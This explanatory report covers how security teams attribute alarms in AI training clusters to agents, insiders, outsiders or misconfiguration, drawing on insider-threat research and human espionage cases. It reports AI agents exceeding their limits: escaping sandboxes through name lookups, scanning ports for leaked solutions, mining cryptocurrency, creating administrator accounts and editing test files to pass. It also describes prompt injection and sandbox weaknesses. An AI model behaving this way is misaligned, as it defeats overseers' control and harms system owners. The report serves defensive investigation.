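# Telling AI agent misbehaviour apart from insider abuse and outside intrusion in training infrastructure

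## What can set off an alarm in an AI training cluster

Companies that build AI models train and test them on clusters, which are large numbers of machines joined by fast networks, together with the accounts and shared services that keep them working. Like other big computer systems, clusters have security alarms. An alarm might go off because a firewall, which filters network traffic, detects a forbidden connection, or because somebody logs in at an unusual hour from an unusual place. In most companies, the security team would then look for an intruder, an employee misusing their access, or a mistake in the settings. In a training cluster, the cause could also be an AI agent, since running agents is part of the cluster's ordinary work. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to do a task over many steps. It can issue the same commands as a human intruder,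 and agents at Alibaba and OpenAI have probed or broken into systems that nobody had told them to touch.

Attribution is a reasoned judgement, with a stated confidence, about which of these candidates caused an event. It is hard without knowing the cluster's normal activity.

### One run from start to finish

Much of what agents do in a training cluster is part of reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In this report, a run is one attempt by one agent at one task, though engineers also use "training run" to mean the whole job, which can contain thousands of attempts. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's agent model ROME, divides the cycle into three stages. First, the agent acts and its environment responds, turn by turn.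 Next, a scorer converts the record of this exchange into a number. Finally, the trainer uses the records and scores to update the model, which then attempts more tasks.

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon runs coding tasks in training. The trainer, the program in charge of the job, hands out a bug report, a copy of the faulty software and a set of tests. A service then starts a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine what the run can reach. The model runs outside the sandbox, on graphics processors elsewhere, and a worker program passes its commands in and brings back the output. In the records that Yan and colleagues sampled, the sandbox was idle 74 to 91 per cent of the time, waiting for the model to produce the next step. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its edits, applies them in a second sandbox and runs the tests there to get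 the score. It leaves out any changes to the files that configure the tests, because an earlier agent had used such a change to bypass the tests. Then it releases both sandboxes.

Coding tasks usually need other people's software as well. Letting every sandbox download packages from the public internet would defeat the isolation, but cutting off the network altogether can change test verdicts, as it did for 11 of 500 reference solutions at Amazon when outbound traffic was off. A common compromise is a mirror, an internal server that supplies copies of public packages. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 describes a mirror that many of the company's sandboxes reached with one shared credential. DeepSeek gives each sandbox its own list of permitted destinations, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). For example, a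 task may use the public index of Python packages but not the one for JavaScript, and the list can change between stages of the task. So traffic that breaks the rules for one run may be routine for another. The rules also have to be enforced where the agent cannot interfere. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, they are enforced by a privileged companion process that the agent cannot change.

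All of this leaves records. The trace contains the run's prompts, reasoning text, tool calls and their results. Telemetry comes from systems outside the agent and includes firewall, login and operating-system logs. For a single run, the trainer can log the task and score, the sandbox service can log when the sandbox was created and deleted, the package mirror can log each package request, and the firewall can log each connection. An investigator may have little besides these records, because the sandbox has probably been deleted by the time someone reads an alert. One unit of DeepSeek's system creates about 3 million sandboxes a day, with a median life of 15.5 or 17.4 minutes, depending on the type.

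### Where the alarms arise

Traffic leaving the cluster is the obvious trigger, since many sandboxes don't need the open internet. But this traffic can look ordinary. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot while being tested on an information-search task, supposedly offline. It sent its queries through the name-lookup service, which networked machines constantly use to translate web addresses into numerical ones.

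Traffic inside the cluster can also raise an alarm. Port scanning, or checking which network services respond, is a standard early step for an intruder. Huang and colleagues write that DeepSeek's agents also scanned ports, looking for reachable mirrors that might hold a ready-made solution to their task.

Logins and permissions are harder to interpret in a training cluster than on an office network. At DeepSeek, humans and agents use the same management interface and authorisation system, and an authorised agent can create sub-projects and grant permissions within them. A log entry for a newly granted permission may therefore be ordinary, and the type of request would not show whether it came from a researcher or an agent.

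When a program suddenly gains administrator rights, the cause may be more serious, depending on where it happens. In Amazon's sandboxes, the agent's code already runs with administrator rights inside the sandbox. Gaining the same rights on the host machine, which also runs other sandboxes, would be an emergency.

Unusual computing load is the noisiest signal. Around 90 per cent of DeepSeek's sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5 per cent of the processor capacity they request, so one that runs at full capacity for an hour stands out. It might be mining cryptocurrency, as an agent did on Alibaba's servers, or the agent might have made a mistake. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that started a command with endless output, which the logging system stored until it filled tens of gigabytes. Another agent searched every file on its machine, including system internals, and crashed the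 core of the operating system. Some surges are caused by scheduling. When two of Amazon's training jobs started together, requests for new sandboxes reached 132 in one second, compared with an average of 1.8.

### What may lie behind an alarm

One cause of alarms specific to AI training clusters is an agent that does something nobody asked for while working on an assigned task. At Alibaba, the task prompts did not request the actions that raised the alarm, and the tasks did not require them.

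An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, deliberately or carelessly, such as an engineer who sells a copy of an unreleased model or one who leaves a password in a public file. An outside attacker has no legitimate access. Someone who logs in with an engineer's stolen password is still an outsider, although the login records will show the engineer's name.

An alarm can also come from a configuration fault, where the system does something its owners did not intend because they set it up wrongly. Yan and colleagues found two such faults at Amazon. In one check, all six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access reached the internet, because only a patched version of the provisioning software installed the block. In another, an unrelated program on the same cluster could run commands inside sandboxes belonging to other work. Amazon has since closed both gaps. The second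 is more troubling for attribution, because it means that activity in an agent's sandbox may not be the agent's doing. The system also did not log requests to run such commands, so nobody could check whether another program had used the opening before.

A fault of this kind often has no effect until something uses it, so alarms with more than one cause are common. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The company found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs, Fortune (2026) reported. The models were doing hacking exercises on what should have been a simulated network, and they had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access. They did in fact have internet access because of a setup error by Irregular,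 the firm that ran the test environment.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access to that misconfiguration. The misconfiguration does explain how the models got access, but it doesn't explain what they did with it. The same post mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the testers deliberately gave a Claude model access to the live internet and it took unauthorised actions there. The model's conduct in that test still needs explaining, even though its access was intended.

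People can also set off an alarm through an agent. An insider may tell an agent to do something forbidden. An outsider may use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent follows them.

### The account, the immediate actor and the instigator

Even in ordinary computer crime, "who did it?" has more than one answer. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates attribution to a machine, to the person who pressed the keys, and to the party ultimately responsible, and argues that the right target depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. In Lin's example, Bill's spreadsheet disappears, and network records show that his supervisor Susan's computer deleted it the evening before. Susan says she did nothing. She may be lying or may have forgotten, somebody may have tricked her into deleting the file, or somebody else may have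 been posing as her.

For a training cluster the useful version of this division has three questions:

- Which account appears in the logs? This is the login or key under which the event took place.
- What was the immediate actor, the person or program whose action directly produced the event?
- Who was the instigator, meaning whoever or whatever caused the immediate actor to act so?

Investigators can often answer the first question from the logs within minutes. That answer doesn't resolve the other two, and if credentials are shared, it may not even narrow down which run was involved.

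Lin's scheme needs two adjustments for training clusters. First, it assumes a human is at the keyboard, but an agent can be the immediate actor with no outside instigator. Second, Lin notes that attribution normally becomes a concern only after investigators have established foul play, and that it doesn't cover accidents. In a training cluster, an agent trying to finish a spreadsheet can do things that look exactly like foul play, so investigators have to start asking who or what acted before they know whether there was a culprit.

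### One alarm and six explanations

Suppose that at 3 a.m. a firewall reports a connection from a training server to an address nobody on the team recognises. The server has sent out 40 megabytes of encrypted data. It hosts several hundred sandboxes, and the account in the log is a service account, which programs use but whose password a dozen engineers also know. Each of the following would produce the same firewall log entry.

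| Origin | What happened | Immediate actor | Instigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, unprompted | The agent cannot build a program with the tools in its sandbox, so it sends the files to an outside build service | The agent | Nobody outside the agent |
| Malicious insider | An engineer copies part of an unreleased model to a private server | The engineer | The engineer |
| Careless insider | While fixing a fault, an engineer sets a script to copy logs to a home computer and forgets about it | The script | The engineer |
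| Outside attacker | Someone who stole the password a month ago sends out a batch of internal files | The attacker | The attacker |
| Configuration fault | An update turns on crash reports to a software supplier, and the rule that should block them is missing | The reporting program | Nobody |
| Mixture of outsider and agent | A stranger hides instructions in the documentation of a public package; the agent reads and follows them | The agent | The stranger |

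The destination and volume of the data might shift the odds a little, but neither would settle the cause. If the team finds the agent's command in a trace, with a timestamp that matches to the second, they can rule out most of the explanations in the table. They can't rule out hidden text planted by an outsider until someone has read what the agent read. If the traces are complete and none contains such a command, a person or a faulty program becomes more likely.

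The team can't easily apply every remedy and skip the question of what caused the alarm, because the remedies differ. Stopping the run halts an agent, but an intruder with a stolen password can still come back through another machine. Resetting passwords may shut out the intruder, but it doesn't change a model's behaviour, since the next run starts from the same model. Something similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026. On 5 and 6 July, responders removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the weakness that agents had been exploiting in the package mirror. On 8 July, agents were on the internet again through a different weakness.

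An agent's effects can outlast its run. Later that month, the same responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts that models had created. If a run that broke the rules also earned a high score, the training update that follows makes such behaviour more likely in later runs, and OpenAI found cases where this had happened. A missing firewall rule, by contrast, stays missing for every other run on the cluster until somebody repairs it, whichever run or person the team has blamed.

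## What models of insider threat say, and how far they fit an AI agent

Researchers have studied malicious employees for longer than the other possible causes of a security alarm. Since 2001, CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has studied people who harmed their own organisations. By 2021 its collection held more than 3,000 incidents, according to Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), whose definition of an insider includes people whose authorised access has ended. Researchers have used such cases to build several models to help security teams decide which employees to investigate. Much of what the models describe, such as debts and grudges, is specific to people, so only some of it can help when investigating a language model.

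### Sabotage, theft, fraud and accidents

The Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018) sorts most malicious cases into sabotage, theft of intellectual property and fraud, and treats unintentional harm separately. CERT's researchers model each type of crime on its own because the types tend to develop differently.

*The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) examines 49 cases of sabotage, in which insiders used computer systems to harm an organisation or a particular person. Thirty of the cases had enough detail to model. Typically, a technical employee expects something, such as a promotion or free use of the company's network, and doesn't get it. He becomes resentful and behaves badly at work, and being reprimanded makes him more resentful. He then prepares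 a way back into the systems, such as an account that nobody else knows about, and attacks after a dismissal or another setback. Of the 49 saboteurs, 84 per cent wanted revenge and 92 per cent attacked after a negative event at work. At the time of the attack, 57 per cent no longer had authorised access, so their logins may have looked much like an outsider's.

People who steal intellectual property usually have less of a grudge. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) identified two main patterns in 48 cases. In 27 of them, an "Entitled Independent", acting mostly alone, came to feel that the product he had worked on was his and took a copy to a new job or a side business. Only a third of these people had expressed dissatisfaction, and 37 per cent took the material just in case, with no specific plan for it. The other 21 cases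 involved an "Ambitious Leader", who planned the theft more carefully and extended his access to take more.

In CERT's scheme, fraud covers unauthorised changes to an organisation's data for personal gain, and theft of information for crimes such as credit card fraud. In banking and finance, only 19 per cent of insider offenders seemed disgruntled, according to Security Magazine's *Refining Insider Threat Profiles*.

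Unintentional harm has no comparable build-up. The 2018 guide's classes include sensitive information sent to the wrong person, lost laptops and paper records, and phishing, in which an outsider tricks an employee into giving up a password or running malicious software.

### The critical path

Shaw, a clinical psychologist who also worked on CERT's models, helped to develop a more general account that follows one person over time. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in 2015, describe four elements that accumulate before a hostile act:

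1. Personal predispositions, such as an alcohol problem, a history of breaking rules or ties to a rival group.
2. Stressors, such as a bereavement, a debt or a bad performance review.
3. Concerning behaviour at work, such as security violations, arguments or unreported foreign travel.
4. A poor response by the organisation. Managers may ignore the signs, or they may dismiss the employee so abruptly that the grievance grows.

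Very few employees show all four, and good management or other mitigating factors can take somebody off the path. Shaw's later overview, *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, adds "crime scripts", the steps people take in committing the act itself.

There is some evidence for each element. One study that Shaw and Sellers cite found that 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. In another, 92 per cent of insiders had experienced at least one negative event at work before giving restricted information to a foreign government. The evidence for the order of the steps is weaker. It comes from an unpublished preliminary analysis, and Shaw and Sellers list the order as something for future research to test. They also concede that the ability to predict who will act is "not well established".

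### Motive, opportunity and capability

An older scheme is based on a person's motive, opportunity and skill to do harm. Moore and colleagues credit it to work by Parker in 1998 and Wood in 2000. *Modeling Expert Judgments of Insider Threat Using Ontology Structure*, by Greitzer, Purl and colleagues, combines it with the critical path in a catalogue of more than 300 individual and organisational factors. In this framework, motive comes from a person's traits together with outside pressures, and opportunity comes from the person's surroundings.

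They tested part of the catalogue on experts. Thirteen specialists rated how worrying they found each of 202 warning signs, and seven of them then ranked 45 made-up cases each, with every case a short list of signs. The number of signs in a case explained 26 per cent of the variation in the rankings, while the sum of the experts' ratings for those signs explained 48 per cent. So the experts gave some signs more weight than others, and a tool that only counted signs would rank cases quite differently from the experts. But the study involved no real offenders, so it can't show whether the experts are right.

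### The trouble with caught offenders

CERT's cases of malicious insiders come largely from courts. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) limits its statistics to publicly known American incidents, mostly from federal criminal courts, and leaves out cases that ended in dismissal or settlement. The data therefore exclude engineers whose employers never noticed the theft and those who left quietly under an agreement. Insiders who behave conspicuously are probably easier to catch, so the models may overstate how often insiders give themselves away. CERT warns in both of its modelling studies that the findings can't be generalised with any confidence.

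Other ways of collecting cases give a more varied picture, though still only of known attackers. *Developing a conceptual model for insider threat* draws on 99 attacks in the UK and on interviews with investigators, managers and coworkers who knew the insider. It describes several routes to an attack, and types of attacker such as "the show off", "the career criminal" and "the addict" as well as the disgruntled employee.

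A collection of offenders also lacks a comparison group. In the 30 sabotage cases that Moore and colleagues modelled, 97 per cent of the insiders had drawn attention for worrying behaviour beforehand, but the cases don't show how common such behaviour is among other employees. Suppose a company of 10,000 people has five future saboteurs, all of whom have behaved worryingly at work, and one in ten of the other employees has too. About 1,000 people would then have behaved that way, and roughly one in 200 of them would be a saboteur. The real proportion might be higher or lower, and we can't work it out from records of saboteurs alone. For the same reason, those records can't support Shaw and Sellers's statement that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts".

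AI companies could do better with agents, because they can keep traces of runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic searched such traces when it reviewed its past test runs. A team can use them to count how often a supposed warning sign appears in harmless runs, though it will still miss any misconduct that its reviewers fail to recognise.

### Testing the models on an agent

Legitimate access is the part of insider threat models that fits an AI agent most easily. The training system gives an agent a sandbox, and often a credential and a route to the package mirror, so the agent doesn't have to break in first.

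An AI agent only partly shares an insider's knowledge of the environment. The 2018 guide points out that employees often know which rules nobody enforces and which technical flaws they could exploit, and that some of them configured the security themselves. An agent usually begins a run knowing much less about the particular cluster. It can learn more by reading files and probing the network, as DeepSeek's agents did when they scanned ports in search of mirrors. Training might also supply some of this knowledge. If a shortcut through one cluster's mirror scored well in earlier runs, the updated model would be more likely to try it again, even with no memory of those runs.

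Misuse by insiders and by agents also resembles ordinary work. Three quarters of CERT's Entitled Independents stole information from their own area of responsibility, where opening the files was part of the job. An agent that searches a mirror for a leaked solution uses the same connection as one that needs a package. The log may record the file's name, but a reviewer has to know the task to see that the request was improper.

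Some of CERT's types of crime fit agents better than others. Sabotage is a poor match because revenge is central to it. An agent that crashes its machine by searching every file does the same damage as a saboteur, but without targeting anyone. Fraud may be a closer match. The agent at Amazon that bypassed its tests altered files to get a result it hadn't earned, though whether a score counts as "personal gain" is debatable. Phishing corresponds fairly closely to prompt injection, since in both an outsider deceives a person or system that already has access.

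Other parts of the human models don't apply to an AI agent. In CERT's repository the most common stressors are termination, with 375 incidents, and resignation, with 245. An agent has no job to lose the way an employee does, and no debts or family troubles, so personnel and financial records are useless for judging it. It also has no colleagues who might report a worrying conversation. In 31 per cent of the financial-sector attacks that Shaw and Sellers cite, somebody else had specific information about the insider's plans or activities. The nearest substitute for that information is the reasoning text in the agent's trace, where the agent may have written down a plan.

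It is also doubtful that punishment would deter an AI agent. In the theft model, fear of being caught makes some people hesitate, although Moore and colleagues note that their data can't show how many. Stopping one run of an agent doesn't deter later runs. Developers can give misconduct a lower score in training, but that works by changing the AI model rather than by deterring it, and it could teach the model to avoid only the misconduct that the scorer detects.

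For the elements that don't transfer directly, one can look for something that plays a similar role.

| Element | In a person | Possible counterpart in an agent | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predisposition | A history of breaking rules | Tendencies acquired in training | Good |
| Stressor | A missed promotion or a debt | A task it cannot finish with the permitted tools | Plausible, and testable |
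| Concerning behaviour | Arguments or security violations | Port scans or repeated attempts to reach blocked addresses | Plausible, though harmless runs may do the same |
| Poor organisational response | Managers ignore warnings | Engineers stop the run but leave the weakness open, or let its high score into the training update | Good |
| Motive | Revenge or money | A high score | Speculative |
| Opportunity | An account that stayed active after a dismissal | A missing firewall rule or a shared credential | Good |
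| Capability | Technical skill | The model's skill together with its tools | Good |

The impossible task is the most useful of these substitutes because investigators can test its effect. Unlike a human stressor, which affects people through their emotions, it would not need to cause distress. If no permitted action can complete the task, only forbidden ones can earn the score, and an agent that keeps trying is more likely to reach them. Investigators could give the same model a solvable and an unsolvable version of a task and compare how often it breaks the rules. If the rates were the same, the analogy would be of little use.

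The entry for motive is much weaker. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, but it doesn't follow that the resulting model wants high scores, or wants anything. This matters because analysts look for motives. Greitzer and colleagues suggest that an analyst may think a case less worth investigating when nothing in it indicates a motive. That may be sensible for a human suspect, but an analyst who did the same with an agent could set aside the correct explanation.

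### Many short runs of one model

According to Moore and colleagues, personal predispositions explain why one employee attacks while coworkers under the same conditions do not. This explanation fails for two runs of the same version of a model, because they have the same predispositions. If only one of them breaks out of its sandbox, the difference must lie in the task, the surroundings or the randomness in how the model chooses its words. Investigators should therefore compare the circumstances of the runs, and should expect a bad tendency to show up more than once. It would be strange for a dozen engineers to make the same odd connection from their sandboxes in one night, but not for a dozen runs of one model. A configuration fault, or text planted in a document that all the runs had read, could also produce this pattern.

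Shaw and Sellers's path can take years, which gives a supervisor time to notice a change in somebody, whereas an agent's run may be over in minutes, and any warning signs within it must appear in that time. It may make more sense to look for the path across runs, as training updates change the model. Training can then do more damage than a negligent manager, because it can reward misconduct rather than just overlook it, as OpenAI found had happened with some of its models. However, treating the model's whole training history like an employee's career is speculative, and the human studies offer no evidence for it.

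### Whether to call an agent an insider

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argue that organisations should treat misaligned AI as an insider risk. They identify two elements in official American definitions of an insider: authorised access, and actions that can do damage, whether intentionally or not. AI models in government can meet both conditions, but most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel" and so may not cover them. They want the government to adapt its existing measures, including continuous monitoring, and to test models adversarially in the settings where they will be used.

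This is a good argument about coverage. The memo goes further and calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people, which is too strong a claim for attribution. A leak may do the same damage whoever is responsible, but identifying a resentful engineer takes different evidence from identifying an agent. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models that misbehave in contrived tests may not do so once deployed.

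*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) takes the comparison further and calls the human analogy "precise". It defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent that acts against human intent because of a flaw introduced in training, with no outside adversary. It describes the most dangerous human insiders as people who have sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. Such people may exist, but they don't much resemble CERT's saboteurs, most of whom wanted revenge. The survey also says that no test before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat. This is true by definition, since the term covers only agents that behave correctly under test. It would not cover the agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which caused trouble during training and testing.

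There is also a case for thinking of agents as attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI self-attacks" for scenarios in which an advanced AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it. The industry leaders, officials and experts consulted for the paper ranked modelling these threats fifth among all priorities for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and could profit from such work.

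An agent starts with legitimate access, like an employee, but it may have to explore an unfamiliar network, like an intruder. An engineer who knows where the model files are doesn't need to scan ports. So an agent that leaves its sandbox may look like an insider in the login records and an outsider in the network records. That combination is a reason to check the traces, though an intruder using a stolen account would also produce it.

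The main objection to calling an agent an "insider" is that the word suggests disloyalty, and so a motive that software may not have. Pistillo and colleagues can reply that the official definitions include carelessness and mistakes. That answers the objection for policy, but in an investigation the word can still lead people to look for a grievance, or for a person. It is safer to use "insider" to describe an agent's access and to leave open why it acted. A team also needs to record whether the insider was an engineer or an agent, so that it can decide whether to suspend an account or stop a training job.

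## Human insider cases in which detection worked or failed

Security teams seldom find out for certain whether they blamed the right party. In six human cases, enough evidence later emerged to check the first explanation. Courts convicted the culprit in three of them and a suspect confessed under oath in a fourth, while the evidence for the other two is mainly the employer's own account. All six became public, so they are a selected sample, like CERT's court cases. They exclude, for example, any theft by an employee that the company still blames on an outside hacker. The cases can therefore help explain why investigations go wrong, but they can't show how often.

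### An employee posing as a hacker

According to Zoho's *Email breach chronicles*, employees of Ubiquiti, an American maker of networking equipment, discovered on 28 December 2020 that somebody had been copying company data. In January, an anonymous sender who claimed to have broken into the network demanded 50 bitcoin, about $1.9 million, to return the data and reveal a "backdoor" in the company's systems. When Ubiquiti refused, the sender published some of the files. The sender was Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer who managed the company's cloud accounts and was on the team responding to the breach. Most of the copying had come through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's real internet address, so the breach had looked like the work of an outside attacker.

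Much of the evidence against Sharp was about timing, which SecureWorld (2021) sets out from the indictment. At 3:16 a.m. on 10 December, Sharp used his own login to open a cloud key that gave access to other credentials. Two minutes later, someone using the VPN connected with the same key. On 21 December, Sharp logged in to GitHub, where Ubiquiti stored its code, and the VPN user connected one minute later. The VPN user's copying stopped at 2:16 the next morning, about when Sharp's home internet connection failed. The connection came back at 2:54, and a minute later the copying resumed from Sharp's home IP address, without the VPN.

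A payment record is evidence against the theory that an outsider produced this pattern by taking over Sharp's laptop. The theory is possible in principle, because such an intruder might have waited for him to log in and would have gone offline whenever his home did. But Sharp had bought the VPN service in July 2020, about six months before the theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*. He told the FBI that he hadn't used it before the breach came to light, and then said that somebody else must have used his PayPal account to pay for it.

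Sharp also set some of the company's logs to expire after one day and renamed session files to make coworkers look responsible, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*. The FBI searched his home on 24 March 2021, about twelve weeks after the discovery. Days later he went to the press as an anonymous whistleblower and blamed an unidentified hacker. Ubiquiti's stock then fell about 20 per cent, losing some $4 billion in market value (Pierson, 2021). Sharp pleaded guilty in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023) reports that the judge rejected his claim that the theft had begun as an "unsanctioned security drill".

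### An outsider on the payroll

KnowBe4, an American cybersecurity company, hired a software engineer in 2024 after four video interviews, reference checks and a background check. He was a North Korean operative using a stolen American identity, according to Security Boulevard's *KnowBe4 Unknowingly Hired Fake North Korean IT Worker* (2024). Security software on his company laptop provided the first signal when it detected that he had started loading malware as soon as he received the laptop.

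When KnowBe4's security staff contacted him, he told them that he had been following a guide to fix a slow router and that this might have caused a compromise, TechSpot reports. That would have made him an innocent employee with an outside attacker on his machine, but it didn't explain why he had altered session history files, transferred potentially harmful files and run unauthorised software. He also said he was unavailable for a video call, and then stopped answering. The staff isolated his laptop about 25 minutes after the first detection.

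At that point they suspected an insider or a foreign state but didn't know who he was. KnowBe4 shared its data with the FBI and the security firm Mandiant, and established that he was a fake worker from North Korea. The company had mailed his laptop to a "laptop farm", a place that keeps work computers for people who control them remotely.

Whether KnowBe4's fake IT worker was an insider is debatable. The company had given him the account and the laptop, so the access logs correctly showed an employee using his own login. But he was using somebody else's name, and the company would not have granted the access if it had known. Staff could cut off the laptop without settling the question, which matters more for prevention. Resetting passwords, a normal response to an outside attacker, would have achieved nothing while he remained on the payroll. Sjouwerman, the chief executive, later added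 ten recommended hiring changes to his account of the incident, *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (2024).

Sjouwerman writes that KnowBe4 lost no data, but the company admits in *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere* that it was partly lucky. An operative who had done the job for a few months before stealing anything would not have set off a malware alert on the first day.

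### Theft and sabotage that looked like work

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had access through his job to confidential material about the company's AI hardware and software. According to his 2024 indictment, he copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those to a personal account. The uploads began in May 2022 and went on for about a year without Google noticing.

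In December 2023 Google detected a further upload, which Ding had made from China. He told a company investigator that he wanted evidence of the work he had done and had no intention of leaving. Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, about 19 months after the first. Google also reviewed camera footage and found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at his American office on several days in December, making it look as if he was there while he was in China. Comparing the badge records with the location of his network connections might have revealed the mismatch sooner.

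A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. He stole more than 2,000 documents according to The Hacker News (2026), or thousands of pages according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge let him remain free until sentencing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. He faced up to 15 years in prison on each espionage count.

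Of the six cases, the one at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is the closest to an attack on a training cluster, because the target was model training. Training jobs fail often, and a deliberate fault can look like an accidental one. If a job stalls or wastes computing time, someone may have sabotaged the code, but a mistake is more likely. The file's edit history may show who changed the code, but not whether they meant harm.

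ByteDance accused a doctoral intern, Tian Keyu, of attacking his own team's training jobs in June and July 2024 by writing and modifying code, according to Marketing-Interactive's summary of an internal notice. The notice gave his motive as dissatisfaction with how the team allocated its resources. That would fit CERT's model of the resentful saboteur, though it is his employer's account. ByteDance dismissed him in August, one to three months after the tampering began.

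The public heard about the sabotage only in October, when posts began to circulate on Chinese social media. ByteDance confirmed it after those posts, Fortune (2024) reports. According to the rumours, the sabotage had disrupted more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. The South China Morning Post reports that the company called these claims exaggerated. In *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, Lv contrasts the company's statement with another rumour, about malware connected with Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In the translation that Futurism published, ByteDance said that the interference affected one research project of the commercial technology team and did not involve the company's large models. That is hard to reconcile with the report by Insurance Journal (2024) that ByteDance was suing Tian over an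 attack on its large language model training infrastructure.

The suit, filed in Beijing, sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, according to TechNode (2024). Its claims are allegations, and ByteDance didn't explain in its October statement what first looked wrong or how it ruled out an ordinary bug. The case is therefore decent evidence that an insider may sabotage model training, but it offers little guidance on recognising such sabotage.

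### A decoy in a chat system

Rippling and Deel are rival companies that sell payroll and personnel management software. In 2025 Rippling came to suspect that one of its payroll managers, Keith O'Brien, was spying for Deel. By Rippling's account, summarised in Entrepreneur, he had searched its internal systems for "Deel" about 23 times a day over four months. An employee may have good reasons to look up a competitor that often. But O'Brien also allegedly searched Rippling's chat system, Slack, 15 times for the name of Michael Roddan, a journalist writing about the companies' feud. Roddan's *Inside the Nasty Feud Between Deel and Rippling* adds that O'Brien searched for the name of Roddan's publication 31 times. Rippling's complaint, quoted in The Tech Sales Newsletter's *Corporate espionage is a “growth hack”*, states that the spy first revealed himself through potentially damaging press.

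The searches pointed to O'Brien but didn't prove that anybody at Deel was directing him, so Rippling set a trap. Its general counsel wrote to Deel's chief financial officer, its head of US legal affairs and one of its outside lawyers, and mentioned a Slack channel called "d-defectors". Former Deel employees who now worked at Rippling supposedly used this channel to share embarrassing information, but in fact nobody had ever used it. Within hours of the letter, according to FindLaw, O'Brien was searching for the channel by name.

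This search was much better evidence than months of ordinary searches, because an employee had no work reason to look for that name. Apart from the people at Rippling who set the trap, only the three recipients and anyone they told should have known it. The search therefore connected the immediate actor, O'Brien, to a possible instigator at Deel, although investigators could not tell from the trap which recipient had passed the name on, or to whom. Investigators can also set decoys for AI agents, but they would have to rule out an agent that simply reads everything it finds.

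Rippling sued Deel in a US federal court in March 2025, and an Irish court ordered O'Brien to hand over his phone. On 1 April he filed an affidavit in Ireland's High Court admitting that he had stolen trade secrets for Deel. Bloomberg Law's *Former Rippling Employee Admits to Spying for Deel in Affidavit* (2025) reports that he dated the scheme to September 2024, when Deel's chief executive, Alex Bouaziz, offered to pay him. Rippling therefore set its trap about six months after the spying began. Fortune (2025) also reports that O'Brien swore that Deel had paid him.

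In June 2025 Rippling amended its complaint to describe Bouaziz as the chief architect of the scheme, according to Nearshore Americas. Deel has denied wrongdoing. O'Brien's confession is strong evidence about his own part but weaker evidence about Bouaziz's, since a man caught spying may gain by blaming whoever he says hired him.

### The FBI's wrong suspect

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Soviet and later Russian intelligence during three periods between 1979 and 2001. For years the FBI looked for the spy at the CIA and settled on an innocent man. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, examines how this happened.

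In 1985 and 1986 the FBI and CIA lost nearly every important human source they had working against the Soviet Union, which was the first sign of a spy. An FBI task force looked for one within the Bureau, but document controls were so poor that it couldn't establish who had had access to two of the most important cases. It didn't investigate any of the employees who knew about those cases, and in September 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. In 1993 a joint FBI and CIA team issued a report that listed 40 CIA employees who had had access to the lost operations, but included no comparable list for the FBI.

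The CIA theory was partly right. One of the 40 was Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had been spying for Moscow and was arrested in 1994. Ames had betrayed two of the FBI's most important Soviet sources in June 1985, and Hanssen betrayed the same two that October. Because both men were spying, Ames's guilt couldn't account for all the losses. When the FBI later searched for a second spy, it again assumed early on that he worked at the CIA.

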